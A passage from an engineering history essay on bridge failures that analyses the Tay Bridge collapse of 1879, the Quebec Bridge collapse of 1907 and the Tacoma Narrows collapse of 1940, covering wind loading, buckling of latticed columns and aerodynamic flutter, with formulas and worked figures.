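The column on the windward side lifts much sooner. If the pier bends as one stiff frame, with its four inner columns halfway between the centre and the edge, the outermost column loses all its load at half that turning effect. A wind load of only about 31 tons is then enough, which is less than the load at force 10. In Martin and MacLeod's fuller model, uplift starts at a wind speed of about 53 mph. The train made this worse, because the wind on its side did more to tip the pier than its weight did to hold it down.

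Bolts anchored the columns to only the top two courses of masonry, and photographs taken after the collapse show that these stones lifted with the column. Once a column lifted, the ties had to carry more of the wind force. Only half of them could help, because one tie in each crossing pair was in compression, and such a slender bar buckles almost at once. In the model, the most heavily loaded tie was in the second level above the base. It failed in a wind of about 66 mph with the lowest strength found in tests, and 68 mph with the average strength.

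Those tests came from David Kirkaldy, who ran a testing works in London and pulled apart five tie assemblies from the bridge for the inquiry. Bouch had counted on 32.5 tons for each tie, but the assemblies broke at an average of 22.2 tons, always at the lugs. The bolt holes were to blame. The foundry had cast them with a taper and nobody had drilled them straight, so each bolt pressed on one edge of its hole and bent the lug as well as pulling it. The stress in the lug is then

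stress = (P/A)(1 + 6e/c)

where P is the pull, A the area of iron resisting it, c the thickness of the lug and e the distance of the pull from the middle of that thickness. Martin and MacLeod calculated that a lug with a straight hole would have held 59 tons. The actual figure of 22.2 tons implies that the taper multiplied the stress by 2.67, which requires e to be 0.28 of c, a plausible amount for a hole tapered that much.

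After the first tie broke, the one above would have taken its load and broken in turn, leaving two groups of three columns with about a third of the original sideways stiffness. Martin and MacLeod present this only as a possible sequence. Their argument depends on the bridge being too weak for a force 10 wind even when undamaged.

### The case for fatigue

Peter Lewis, the materials engineer who studied the Dee girder, and his colleague Ken Reynolds think the lugs were already cracked. They enlarged the inquiry's photographs and found lines on one broken lug like those a crack leaves when it stops and starts again. They also found about six lugs with one side broken and the other intact. Painters had told the inquiry that passing trains shook the bridge hard enough to spill water from a pail, and workmen put the sideways movement at 2 to 3 inches. Lewis and Reynolds propose that a slight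 kink in the track set the high girders swaying, which loosened joints and made cracks grow a little with each train (a later section explains how). If they are right, many ties were already useless before the last train arrived.

They also doubt that the wind was strong enough. The inquiry's experts had calculated that toppling a pier would take about 35 lb/ft². Benjamin Baker, an engineer who gave evidence for Bouch, examined walls, signal boxes and loose track ballast near the bridge and concluded that the pressure had not exceeded 15 lb/ft². Petroski notes that a photograph of the wreck shows tall factory chimneys undamaged in the background.

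The 35 lb/ft² figure is the pressure needed to overturn an undamaged pier in one piece. Martin and MacLeod's ties break at wind speeds of 66 to 68 mph, which correspond to only 22 or 23 lb/ft² by Smeaton's rule. The court also rejected Baker's estimate, because the buildings he had examined were more sheltered than the girders.

Some of the disagreement over pressure is about definitions. Lewis and Reynolds equate winds of force 10 and 11 with 10.5 to 14 lb/ft², less than half Martin and MacLeod's figures for the same winds. The lower range is close to the pressure of the moving air itself. The force on a bar is greater because suction behind it adds to the pressure in front, and because the wind is stronger at the height of the track. The physicist George Stokes told the inquiry in 1880 that readings from ordinary instruments needed multiplying by 1.4 to 2 for similar reasons.

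Nobody measured the wind at the bridge. The captain of a training ship moored nearby judged it force 10 or 11. An observer near Dundee, using a scale from 0 to 6, recorded a 6 at 9 pm, the only 6 in 1,696 readings over the life of the bridge. Course material from the Open University, where Lewis taught, uses the damage on land to estimate a wind of 55 mph with gusts of 63, and perhaps slightly more at track level. That estimate is only a few miles an hour below the speed required in Martin and MacLeod's model.

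Their reply on fatigue is less secure. They estimated that trains had made the piers sway 74,000 times. Modern cast iron of similar strength survives about a million reversals at 47% of its breaking load. They calculated that gusts had used up only 7% of the lugs' fatigue life. In 2011 Lewis and another colleague, Colin Gagg, objected that Victorian iron was poorer than modern iron. In *Fatigue Theory*, Martin revised the figures to 370,000 sways and 16% of the fatigue life, or 62% if the iron could endure only 33% of its breaking load. None of these figures implies failure by fatigue alone, but the result depends heavily on the assumed quality of the iron. In their 2026 literature review, *The Tay Bridge disaster of 1879*, Martin and Shiels consider the modern challenges "rebutted comprehensively", but Martin wrote the rebuttals.

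The wind explanation remains stronger, because a gale of the reported strength could have broken even uncracked lugs of the kind Kirkaldy tested. Fatigue and loose joints may well have lowered the wind speed at which the bridge fell. Lewis and Reynolds also accept that the wind that night contributed to the collapse.

### The 56-pound rule

The Board of Trade soon acted on Yolland and Barlow's request. It appointed both men to a commission with Stokes and two leading engineers, John Hawkshaw and William Armstrong. The commission compared pressures and speeds recorded at Bidston Observatory, near Liverpool, and found that the highest pressure in a gale was roughly

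P = V²/100

where V is now the average speed over an hour. This is twice Smeaton's pressure for the same speed, which amounts to assuming that the strongest gusts blow about 1.4 times as fast as the hourly average.

In 1881 the commission recommended that railway bridges should withstand a wind pressure of 56 lb/ft², with a factor of safety of 4, or 2 where only the bridge's weight kept it from overturning. A designer could apply the rule without knowing anything about gusts. The allowance was more than five times the figure Bouch had taken from Airy, but according to *Wind Theory*, modern British codes would also require more than 50 lb/ft² for the Tay Bridge. Barlow designed the replacement bridge, which opened in 1887 on much wider piers.

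Baker and John Fowler used the 56-pound rule for the Forth Bridge (1890), whose main spans are 1,710 ft (521 m) long. During construction Baker set up wind gauges on an island in the Forth, including a board of 300 square feet and small ones of 1.5 square feet. In strong gales the large board registered less pressure per square foot than the small ones. This supported Airy's idea that gusts do not press equally across a large surface, and suggested that 56 lb/ft² was excessive for such long spans. Baker could not say how much an engineer could safely reduce it for a given bridge.

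### Davenport's theory of gusts

The Canadian engineer Alan Davenport supplied a method in 1961. He treated the wind as a steady average speed plus random gusts of many sizes, and used measurements to find how much of the variation came from slow, wide gusts and how much from quick, narrow ones. Narrow gusts largely cancel out over a long span, because some parts of it are in a gust while others are in a lull. Gusts that arrive in time with the structure's natural sway have a larger effect. Adding up these contributions gives σ, the standard deviation of the load, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. The largest load to expect in a storm is then

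peak load = average load + gσ

where g is usually between 3 and 4 and depends on how long the storm lasts and how quickly the load varies. Suppose that the average wind load on a short span is 20 tons, σ is 4 tons and g is 3.5. The designer should then allow for 34 tons. On a longer span where gusts cancel more, σ might be only a tenth of the average load instead of a fifth, and the allowance would fall from 1.7 times the average to 1.35 times. Davenport's method thus replaced a single pressure for every bridge with one that depends on the bridge's size, stiffness and site. It does not cover oscillations in which the bridge's own motion draws energy from the wind, which destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

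Smeaton's table was an early measurement of wind pressure, but the collapse of 1879 was the clearest first sign of the danger wind posed to a tall railway bridge. Engineers at the time could calculate whether a given sideways force would overturn a pier, but not the greatest force that gusts would put on a whole span. A crude, conservative rule introduced in 1881 protected bridges from that force for eighty years before a theory to predict it appeared in 1961.

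## The Quebec Bridge, 1907: buckling of built-up columns

The Forth Bridge had shown that steel could carry trains across very long spans. On 29 August 1907, a bridge of the same type with a slightly longer main span collapsed while workers were building it over the St Lawrence River near Quebec. The bridge's own weight, not wind, buckled steel columns near one of the piers at a stress well below what its engineers had allowed.

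### A pair of brackets and a hanging span

A cantilever is a beam held at one end only, like a shelf bracket. A cantilever bridge has a steel tower on each main pier, with one arm reaching over the river and another, the anchor arm, reaching back towards the shore. Masonry holds down the shore end of the anchor arm so the pair cannot tip into the river. A simpler span hangs between the tips of the two river arms. The steel along the top of the arms is in tension and the steel along the bottom is in compression, with the greatest forces beside the piers.

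Builders can extend a cantilever bridge outwards from its piers without scaffolding in the channel, which suited a deep river full of drifting ice. The Quebec Bridge Company first planned a main span of 1,600 ft. According to the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), the company's consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper of New York, recommended 1,800 ft (549 m) in May 1900. The longer span would put the piers nearer the shore, in shallower water, where they would suffer less from ice and take at least a year less to build. It would also be 90 ft longer than the spans of the Forth Bridge, then the longest in the world.

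The Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania won the contract. Its designing engineer, Szlapka, designed the main spans, and Cooper approved the drawings.

### Four ribs and a lattice

The Forth Bridge's main compression members were large tubes of riveted plate. American bridge works were not equipped to make these, so Szlapka used a type of column that had served well on smaller bridges. Each piece of the lower chord (the line of members along the bottom of the arm) had four upright steel ribs side by side. According to Griggs (2021), each outer rib in the piece that failed consisted of four plates riveted face to face, all 15/16 inch thick and three of them 54 inches deep. This piece was 57 ft long and 5½ ft wide, with 781 square inches of steel in its cross-section. Solid plates joined the ribs near the ends. Between these plates, only a lattice of light diagonal bars, riveted across the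 top and bottom, held the ribs together. Each bar had a cross-section of 1.15 square inches at its narrowest.

The steel bar from the first section shows why builders spread the metal out in this way. As a solid column 100 mm square and 10 m long, it buckles at 165 kN. Suppose a builder saws it in half lengthwise and stands the halves 200 mm apart, centre to centre. If the halves bend together as one column, Euler's formula gives a buckling load of about 2,000 kN, twelve times that of the solid column. Without a lattice to join them, each half bends on its own and the pair buckles at about 41 kN.

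Friedrich Engesser, a professor at Karlsruhe in Germany, worked out how good the lattice has to be. In 1889 he had extended Euler's theory to metal stressed beyond its elastic range, and in 1891 he turned to columns made of several parts. When a latticed column bows, the lattice bars stretch or shorten a little and the ribs slide lengthwise past each other. This lets the column bow further, so it buckles at a lower load:

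P = P_E / (1 + P_E/S)

P_E is Euler's load for ribs that act perfectly together, which is 2,000 kN in the example above. S is the shear stiffness of the lattice, its resistance to the sliding, expressed as a force. If S is 20,000 kN, the column buckles at about 1,800 kN, a tenth below P_E. If S is 2,000 kN, the column buckles at 1,000 kN, half of P_E.

Sound diagonal bars are seldom that flexible. In the example, steel wires about 4 mm thick would provide an S of 2,000 kN. But loose rivets have the same effect as thin bars, because the ribs can slide before the bars carry any load.

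For the Quebec chord, Euler's formula gives a buckling load of roughly 830,000 kN. Engesser's correction, assuming tight rivets, reduces this to about 170,000 kN, but the chord failed at about 62,000 kN. Even the corrected formula would therefore not have shown that the design was unsafe. The lattice was too weak as well as too flexible, and finding its strength requires a further calculation.

### How a slight tilt overloaded the rivets

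The push on a column never runs exactly along its axis. If it is tilted by a small angle θ, measured in radians, part of it acts sideways:

V = Pθ

The lattice has to carry this sideways force V from rib to rib. The commission took the load in the chord at collapse to be 14 million pounds, or 62,000 kN. A tilt of 0.0066, about 1 in 150, then produces a sideways force of about 410 kN, and the most heavily loaded lattice bars each carry 54% of it, or 220 kN. In tests, the rivets holding such bars began to slip at about that load, and the bars broke at about 265 kN. Over the length of the chord, this tilt means only that the compressive force enters 2¼ inches to one side of the centre and leaves 2¼ inches to the other.

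The method of erection made such a tilt likely. Neighbouring pieces of the chord at first touched only along their upper or lower edges, and workers bolted them together loosely until the growing load closed the gap. To rivet a joint, they had to remove its bottom cover plate, usually for ten days to two weeks. One joint on the river arm had no bottom cover plate for nearly all of August 1907.

Once the chord began to bow, its curve increased the tilt and therefore the force on the lattice. The commission called its explanation tentative. By its figures, the bend that inspectors measured two days before the collapse should already have broken the lattice, unless the ribs' own resistance to bending was helping the lattice.

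### An underestimated weight

About two thirds of the stress in the main members came from the bridge's own weight. That weight depends on the size of the members, which must in turn be large enough to carry it. Designers usually guess the weight, size the members, calculate what they weigh, and repeat the process until the guessed and calculated weights agree. Szlapka never repeated the process. In April 1904 he told the company that the bridge would weigh no more than about 62.7 million pounds, but the final figure was about 73.8 million, 18% more.

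The commission wrote that nobody had offered a satisfactory explanation of the error, though later writers often say that Szlapka had kept the weight from the 1,600 ft design. The commission attributed the failure to recalculate partly to Szlapka's confidence in his figures and partly to haste. The company could not pay for the main spans until the Canadian government agreed to guarantee its bonds in 1903, and after that the drawing office was under pressure to keep the workshops supplied. By early 1905 the drawings of the anchor arm were complete enough for someone to calculate its weight to within 1 or 2%, but apparently nobody did. Cooper discovered the error from a report dated 1 February 1906, when part of the anchor arm was already standing. He estimated that it raised the stresses by 7 to 10%, judged this safe and let the work go on.

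The permitted stresses were already high. Cooper allowed up to 165 MPa under extreme loads. The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908) gives a maximum of 117 MPa for the Forth Bridge, which was made of stronger steel. Cooper had apparently assumed that the Quebec steel would stay elastic up to 221 MPa, but the commission thought the elastic limit of the riveted plates might be not much above 186 MPa, which is little more than a tenth above the stress Cooper allowed.

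Neither mistake fully explains the collapse, because the chord failed at about 124 MPa, three quarters of the stress Cooper allowed. The correct weight would have led Szlapka to thicken the ribs, but this would not have reduced the force on the lattice, which depends on the total load. He had used the same lattice on a chord with a cross-section of 301 square inches as on this one of 781, so he would probably not have strengthened the lattice for a slightly thicker chord. The commission concluded that underestimating the weight had hastened the disaster and was a serious enough error to condemn the bridge even if the chords had been sound.

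### August 1907

Workers began to build the hanging span in mid-July 1907, and the force in the lower chords rose quickly. On 6 August Norman McLure, Cooper's inspector at the site, reported that two ribs were out of line at a joint in the river arm. Griggs recounts that Cooper, who was directing the work from New York, later said he began to feel "uneasy" when this report arrived. Cooper telegraphed to ask how the bend had happened. John Deans, the chief engineer of the Phoenix company, blamed the workshop. Cooper suspected a blow from a beam during erection. McLure was fairly sure the ribs had bent after coming under load, but the three men were still exchanging letters about it three weeks later.

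On the morning of 27 August, inspectors found a much worse bend in the ninth piece of the anchor arm's lower chord, close to the main pier. One rib was 2¼ inches out of line, up from the ¾ inch McLure had measured little more than a week before. The foreman decided to stop work, but changed his mind overnight. Edward Hoare, the Quebec company's chief engineer, agreed that work could continue, partly because he feared that idle men would leave for the season. Phoenix's engineer at the site argued that the chord must have left the workshop crooked, because he knew how carefully his superiors had worked and the stress was still far below the permitted maximum.

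The engineers did not want to discuss the bends by telegraph or telephone, apparently because the workmen were already anxious, so McLure went to New York and met Cooper shortly after 11 am on 29 August. Cooper believed that work had stopped. At 12.16 pm he telegraphed the Phoenix office in Pennsylvania, not the bridge: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." McLure had promised to wire Cooper's decision to the site but did not. The telegram arrived at 1.15 pm and Deans read it at about 3 pm, but he only arranged a meeting for when McLure arrived from New York. When they met late in the afternoon, the engineers decided to wait until morning, and the bridge fell at almost the same minute.

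The collapse took no more than 15 seconds. The ninth pieces on both sides of the anchor arm gave way almost together, and the whole southern half of the bridge came down. Eleven of the 86 men at work survived. According to ENR, the dead included 33 Mohawk ironworkers. The commission believed that no action after 27 August could have saved the bridge, but that better judgement could have prevented the deaths.

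### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2* quotes The Engineering Record's first reaction, that probably no structure had ever received more careful attention. The day after the collapse, the Canadian government appointed a royal commission of three engineers. The commissioners blamed the collapse on errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper, but did not attribute these errors to negligence, cost-cutting or a lack of ordinary professional knowledge.

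The commission's own search showed how little the profession knew about built-up columns. It found 176 usable American tests, and the largest column tested had a cross-section of less than 33 square inches, under a twentieth of the Quebec chord's. Szlapka testified that after a considerable search he had found only one method for calculating lattice bars, in the American textbook *Modern Framed Structures*. The commission found little more. A consulting engineer drew its attention to an article published in a German journal in December 1907 by Prandtl, who had earlier worked out how beams buckle sideways. Engesser then wrote to the same journal with his own method and pointed out that he had published it years before.

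Some American engineers may have read Engesser in German, but his work had evidently not reached the textbooks or office methods that bridge designers used. When the commission applied his rule for the strength of lattice bars to the Quebec chord, it got a bar of 7.04 square inches, six times the size Szlapka had used. Prandtl's method gave 3.5 or 5.9 square inches, depending on the load assumed. The textbook's method gave anything from 0.75 to 3.36, depending on the column formula used. Szlapka's modified version of this method, done correctly, gives 0.37, and he considered the 1.15 he used a generous allowance. If he had tried a few other assumptions, he would have seen from the spread of answers that the method was unreliable.

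Cooper could also have tested a chord. The Phoenix works had the most powerful compression-testing machine in the world, and the company's president had ordered his staff to make any special test the engineers asked for. They tested the steel bars that would carry tension but none of the large compression members. Brady reports in *The Quebec Bridge collapse* that Cooper turned down testing for lack of time.

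The company finally made the test in November 1907, on a one-third scale model of the failed chord. The model broke without warning at a stress of about 185 MPa, when the lattice rivets sheared. In January the commissioners tested a second model, with two ribs instead of four and a lattice about twice as strong. Its lattice held until the ribs gave way at 255 MPa. The comparison is not exact, since the second model was also shorter and the machine's readings were doubtful, but the first test alone had shown how the chord would fail. That test took less than three months to arrange, and Szlapka had begun the final design more than four years before the collapse.

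Lack of knowledge explains why Szlapka and Cooper chose a weak lattice and why nobody else objected. It does not excuse the missing test, which needed no theory, or the weight calculation, which was routine. The way the project was organised made both mistakes harder to catch. The Phoenix company designed the bridge it was to build, the government's approval was a formality, and everyone relied on Cooper. In the last week, no engineer at the site was competent to judge what the bends meant. A better-run project would probably have discovered the weakness even without Engesser's work.

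### Column tests and lattice rules after 1907

After the disaster, American engineers carried out new column tests that they had already been discussing. At the University of Illinois, Arthur Talbot and Herbert Moore measured the stress in individual lattice bars and published their results in 1910. The sideways force on the lattice was roughly 1 to 3% of the load on the column. At Quebec, the rivets would have begun to slip when this force reached 0.66% of the load. By 1910 the American railway engineers' standard specification required designers to size lattice bars for a definite sideways force, calculated from the column formula.

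The Canadian government had the bridge rebuilt to a new design, with much heavier chords and with joints that workers could rivet fully before adding more steel. In September 1916 the new middle span fell into the river as workers were hoisting it into place, and 13 men died, according to UNC Charlotte. Workers raised a replacement the following year, and the bridge still stands.

The collapse of 1907 was the first clear sign that a large latticed column could fail through its lattice, although tests in the late 1870s had already led bridge builders to reject several types of built-up column. Engesser published a theory of how such columns buckle in 1891, sixteen years before the collapse. A design rule followed in about 1910, nineteen years after the theory but only three after the bridge fell.

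## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940: wind-driven oscillation

After the Quebec collapse, engineers preferred suspension bridges for the longest spans, because cables in tension cannot buckle. The Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco reached a span of 4,200 ft (1,280 m) in 1937. On 7 November 1940, four months after it opened, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a wind of 42 mph (19 m/s). It had the third-longest suspension span in the United States. By Smeaton's rule, such a wind exerts a pressure of only about 9 lb/ft², less than a sixth of the pressure in the British rule of 1881. The bridge failed by flutter, an oscillation that grows because the structure's own motion causes it to absorb energy from the wind.

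### Suspension bridges damaged by wind

Samuel Brown, who built the chain bridge over the Tweed, also built the Chain Pier at Brighton in 1823. Its deck hung from chains, like a suspension bridge's, and a gale brought part of it down in 1836. William Reid, an army officer, published observations and a sketch of the collapse. *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (2015) treats the collapse as a case of the same twisting instability that later destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. In 1839 a gale wrecked part of the roadway of Thomas Telford's bridge over the Menai Strait in Wales. The Wheeling Bridge over the Ohio River, with a span of 1,010 ft (308 m), fell in 1854. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015) lists it with Brighton among the bridges that twisted before they collapsed.

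John Roebling, the leading American builder of suspension bridges, reviewed these failures before designing his own. Petroski (American Scientist, 2004) writes that Roebling saw wind as the greatest threat to such bridges. He made his decks heavy, stiffened them with trusses and ran diagonal stay cables from the towers to the deck to limit motion. The Brooklyn Bridge (1883) has all three features. Roebling could not calculate how wind sets a deck moving, but his rule of thumb worked for the spans he built.

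The last major failure of this kind in the nineteenth century was the collapse of the Niagara-Clifton Bridge in 1889. By the 1930s, the best designers blamed the early collapses on heavy traffic and poor workmanship, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*.

### Deflection theory

A heavy vehicle on one half of a suspension bridge pulls that half down and lets the other half rise. To limit this movement, builders fix a stiffening girder or truss along each side of the deck. Early methods of calculation treated the cable as if it kept its original shape under the load, which made the girder's task look harder than it was. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan published a better method, deflection theory, in 1888. In it, the bending moment in the girder is

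M = M₀ − hy − (H + h)v

M₀ is the moment the load would cause without the cable. H is the horizontal pull of the cable under the bridge's own weight, h is the extra pull due to the load, y is the cable's sag at a given point, and v is the deck's downward movement under the load at that point. The older methods left out the last term. Its effect is large when H is large, so in a long, heavy bridge the cables carry most of the load and the girder can be slender.

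The Tacoma bridge's girders contributed little to its vertical stiffness. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a pull of 58,300 kN in each of the two cables, along with the bending stiffness of the deck. These figures imply that if a load pushed one half of the main span down in a smooth wave and the other half up by the same amount, the cables would provide about 98.6% of the resistance and the girders 1.4%. Making the girders ten times as stiff would have reduced the movement by little more than a tenth.

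Leon Moisseiff, a New York engineer, first used the theory for a large bridge, the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 ft and no stiffening truss, but its deck was wide and very heavy. In 1933 Moisseiff and Frederick Lienhard extended the theory to sideways wind loads and found that the cables carry much of the load there too, so decks could be narrower as well as shallower.

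The theory was correct for steady loads, and engineers still use it. But it does not cover oscillation, in which a small force can build up a large movement if it acts at the right moment in every cycle.

### Galloping Gertie

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had designed a bridge at Tacoma with stiffening trusses 25 ft deep. Moisseiff, brought in as a consultant, replaced them with cheaper solid plate girders 8 ft (2.4 m) deep. According to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, he also lengthened the main span by 200 ft, to 2,800 ft (853 m). The deck had only two traffic lanes and was 39 ft (12 m) wide.

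The girders' depth was 1/350 of the span and the deck's width was 1/72, proportionally narrower than on any earlier bridge. The corresponding fractions for the Golden Gate Bridge are about 1/170 and 1/47. In cross-section, the Tacoma deck was a squat H, with the roadway as the crossbar and a solid girder at each edge. Wind could not pass through the girders as it could through a truss, and an open H shape has very little resistance to twisting.

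The deck began to move up and down in waves while workers were still building it. After the bridge opened on 1 July 1940, drivers sometimes saw the cars ahead sink out of sight and reappear, and people called it Galloping Gertie. Other slender bridges of the late 1930s also moved in the wind. Engineers had added cables to some of them, but Petroski recounts that they disagreed about whether to run these from the tops of the towers to the deck or from the bottoms of the towers to the main cables.

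At Tacoma, engineers fitted hydraulic buffers at the towers, tied the side spans to concrete blocks on the ground, and fixed short diagonal ties between the deck and the main cables at mid-span. None of this stopped the waves in the deck. The authority that owned the bridge hired Frederick Farquharson, a professor at the University of Washington, to study models of it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* notes that engineers had already found the vertical motion to be self-limiting and unlikely to cause harm. They were right, but a different motion destroyed the bridge.

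### The morning of 7 November

Early that morning the wind was blowing at 38 mph, and the deck was moving up and down in waves, with eight or nine still points along the main span. Farquharson timed the motion at 38 cycles a minute (0.63 Hz) and put the height from crest to trough at 3 ft. By 10 am the wind had risen to 42 mph.

A few minutes later the two halves of the main span abruptly began to twist in opposite directions, at first about 14 times a minute and then 12, while the middle of the span stayed still. The roadway tilted by up to 45 degrees each way. The three people on the bridge crawled to safety, but Farquharson failed to rescue a dog from an abandoned car. At 11.02 am a 600 ft section of roadway fell into the water, and almost all the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later.

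Farquharson and others filmed the twisting. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015), in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse*, found that most video copies show it at one and a half times its real speed because technicians assumed the wrong camera speed. One full twist lasts 3⅓ seconds on the videos but took 5 seconds by Farquharson's stopwatch.

The bridge's cables largely determined this rate. The deck's natural twisting frequency is the rate at which it would swing if twisted and released. The cables' tension and the masses that Song and colleagues list are enough to calculate this frequency as about 0.19 Hz, compared with the 0.2 Hz that Farquharson measured.

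### Resonance with vortices

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* compared the bridge to a pendulum that someone taps at the right moments. The comparison describes resonance, in which a force repeated at a structure's natural frequency builds up a large oscillation. Physics textbooks began using this explanation in the 1960s, and some still do.

The wind that morning was fairly steady, so gusts cannot have supplied the regular taps. A steady wind can still exert a regular force. When it flows past a blunt object, whirls of air called vortices break away from the upper and lower edges in turn and push the object up and down. Their frequency is

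f = SU/D

Wind flowing past an object sheds vortices at a frequency f = SU/D, where U is the wind speed, D is the height of the object facing the wind, and S is a number that depends on its shape. For the Tacoma deck, S was about 0.11 and D was 2.44 m, so a wind of 18.8 m/s would shed vortices at about 0.85 Hz, which STRUCTURE and several other accounts round to 1 Hz. The deck was twisting at 0.2 Hz. For the vortices to match this, the wind would have had to drop to about 4.5 m/s (10 mph).

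Resonance of this kind does fit the earlier vertical waves. Once a deck is moving, it can pull the timing of the vortices towards its own frequency, an effect called lock-in. Song and colleagues simulated the air flow and the bridge together, starting with the deck at rest. The vortices first set the deck moving in ten half-waves at 0.78 Hz, which is about a quarter higher than the real frequency, but the pattern is similar. In another simulation, where the deck could not twist, the waves stopped growing at a moderate height.

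Lock-in also works only within a limited range of wind speeds. *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, by the physicists Daniel Green and William Unruh, argues that the wind would have had to be implausibly well tuned to produce such violent twisting by resonance. Flutter can begin at any wind speed above a threshold, so it needs no such tuning.

### How the wind cancels damping

Every structure has some damping, meaning that friction in its joints and materials drains energy from any oscillation. Robert Scanlan, an American engineer who worked on aircraft flutter in the 1940s and later on bridges, found a way to calculate when the wind supplies energy faster than damping removes it. For a short length of deck, Scanlan, in *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges*, starts from the equation

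I(α̈ + 2ζωα̇ + ω²α) = M

Here α is the angle of twist, α̇ is the speed of twisting and α̈ is the rate at which that speed changes. I is now the deck's moment of inertia, its resistance to being set turning, and ω is 2π times the natural frequency. The damping ratio ζ is the structure's damping as a fraction of the amount that would just prevent it from swinging at all. M is the twisting moment that the wind exerts on the deck. Leaving out a part that depends on vertical motion, Scanlan writes it as

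M = ρU²B²(K A₂* Bα̇/U + K² A₃* α)

where ρ is the density of air, B is the width of the deck and K stands for Bω/U. A₂* and A₃* are numbers that engineers measure in a wind tunnel for each shape of deck, and both vary with the wind speed. The A₃* part depends on the angle, so it acts like a small change in the deck's stiffness. The A₂* part depends on the speed of twisting, as damping does, and once K is written out it comes to ρB⁴ωA₂*α̇.

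When A₂* is negative, the wind opposes the motion and adds to the damping. When A₂* is positive, the wind pushes the deck in the direction in which it is already turning. It exactly cancels the structure's own damping when

A₂* = 2Iζ/(ρB⁴)

For the Tacoma deck, I is about 157,000 kg m² per metre of length, B is 12 m and ρ is 1.25 kg/m³. If the damping ratio was 1%, A₂* only had to exceed 0.12 for the total damping to become negative and the swings to grow. At a total damping ratio of −1%, for example, each swing is about 6.5% larger than the one before, so the twisting doubles every eleven swings, or in just under a minute at Tacoma.

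A₂* can become positive because of the way vortices cross the deck. When the windward edge tilts up, the wind breaks away from the top of the windward girder and forms a large vortex above the roadway. The low pressure inside the vortex first pulls the windward edge further up. By the time the deck is swinging back, the vortex has drifted across the roadway, where it pulls the leeward edge up and reinforces the swing. The same happens on the underside in the next half of the cycle. The deck's twisting sets the timing of these vortices, so they form at 0.2 Hz rather than at 0.85 Hz, as they would if the deck were at rest.

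If the wind is too slow, the vortex arrives at the wrong time and the deck loses energy. Allan Larsen, a Danish bridge engineer, worked out this process in *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (2000). He put the critical wind speed at about four times the product of the twisting frequency and the deck width. Song and colleagues' simulation is consistent with this. The simulated deck twisted only slightly at 8 m/s (18 mph), but at 9 m/s (20 mph) the twisting kept growing.

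The 42 mph wind was therefore about twice the bridge's critical speed, yet the bridge had moved up and down for hours in winds of nearly 40 mph without twisting. The ties at mid-span most likely delayed the twisting. When the two halves of the deck twist in opposite directions, the middle of each main cable has to shift lengthwise, and the ties resisted this. Shortly after 10 am, the band that clamped the ties to the north cable slipped, and the federal investigators concluded that this probably started the twisting.

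### From aircraft wings to bridge decks

Aircraft designers had known about flutter since the First World War. Theodore Theodorsen, an American aerodynamicist, published a theory of it for thin wings in 1935, three years before work began at Tacoma. Moisseiff could not have used this theory to calculate the bridge's critical wind speed, because air flows smoothly around a thin wing but breaks away from the sharp edges of a bridge deck, producing quite different forces. A wing also usually flutters by bending and twisting together, while a deck like Tacoma's can flutter by twisting alone. A wind-tunnel test on a model of the deck would have revealed the danger without any theory, but suspension bridge designers did not routinely run such tests.

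The federal government appointed two bridge engineers and Theodore von Karman, a leading aerodynamicist, to investigate. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), includes tests by a colleague of von Karman's on a model of a short section of the deck. The tests showed how the wind's effect on the damping changed with wind speed, and they gave much the same critical speed as Larsen's later work. A 1:234 model of the whole bridge did not give a sensible figure for the critical speed.

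The report's conclusions, which STRUCTURE reprints, were more cautious than this evidence warranted. The investigators attributed the vertical waves to turbulence in the wind and noted only that twisting, once started, tended to grow in strong winds. They mainly blamed the bridge's extraordinary flexibility. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, still considers their account of the event the most accurate and suspects that too few people have read it.

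The investigators also explained that the old failures had not worried anyone because engineers had not realised that forces which had destroyed much lighter and shorter bridges could affect one of this size. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, published a history of suspension bridges that had failed in the wind and argued that engineers had forgotten them. The two explanations are compatible. A designer who had read about Brighton and Wheeling could still have thought that a modern bridge's weight protected it from wind, as it does from traffic. The Tacoma deck, however, was exceptionally light for its length.

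Farquharson and his colleagues tested models of the old bridge and its replacement through the 1940s and published five reports on the work. In 1948 Friedrich Bleich, at Columbia, tried to calculate the collapse from Theodorsen's theory. Scanlan calls this a clear misapplication of the theory. After about 1950, research slowed for a dozen years.

Scanlan and his student John Tomko published their method in 1971. They hung a model of a short piece of deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it swinging and worked out A₂* and the other coefficients from how the motion grew or died away. Only the shape of the model has to match the real bridge, because the engineer puts the bridge's mass, stiffness and damping into the equations afterwards. The measurements also confirmed that wing theory was unsuitable, because A₂* changes sign as the wind speed rises for many bridge decks but not for wings. In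 the 1990s two groups used such measurements to predict the behaviour of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge, the longest suspension bridge of its time, to within 10%. Scanlan still worried that air may not flow round such small models exactly as it does round a real bridge.

Textbooks continued to cite Tacoma as a case of resonance. In 1991, Billah and Scanlan set out to correct them in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*. As Olson and colleagues summarise the argument, resonance peaks at one wind speed, while at Tacoma the wind amplified the twisting more strongly as its speed rose.

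### Could the structure have switched by itself?

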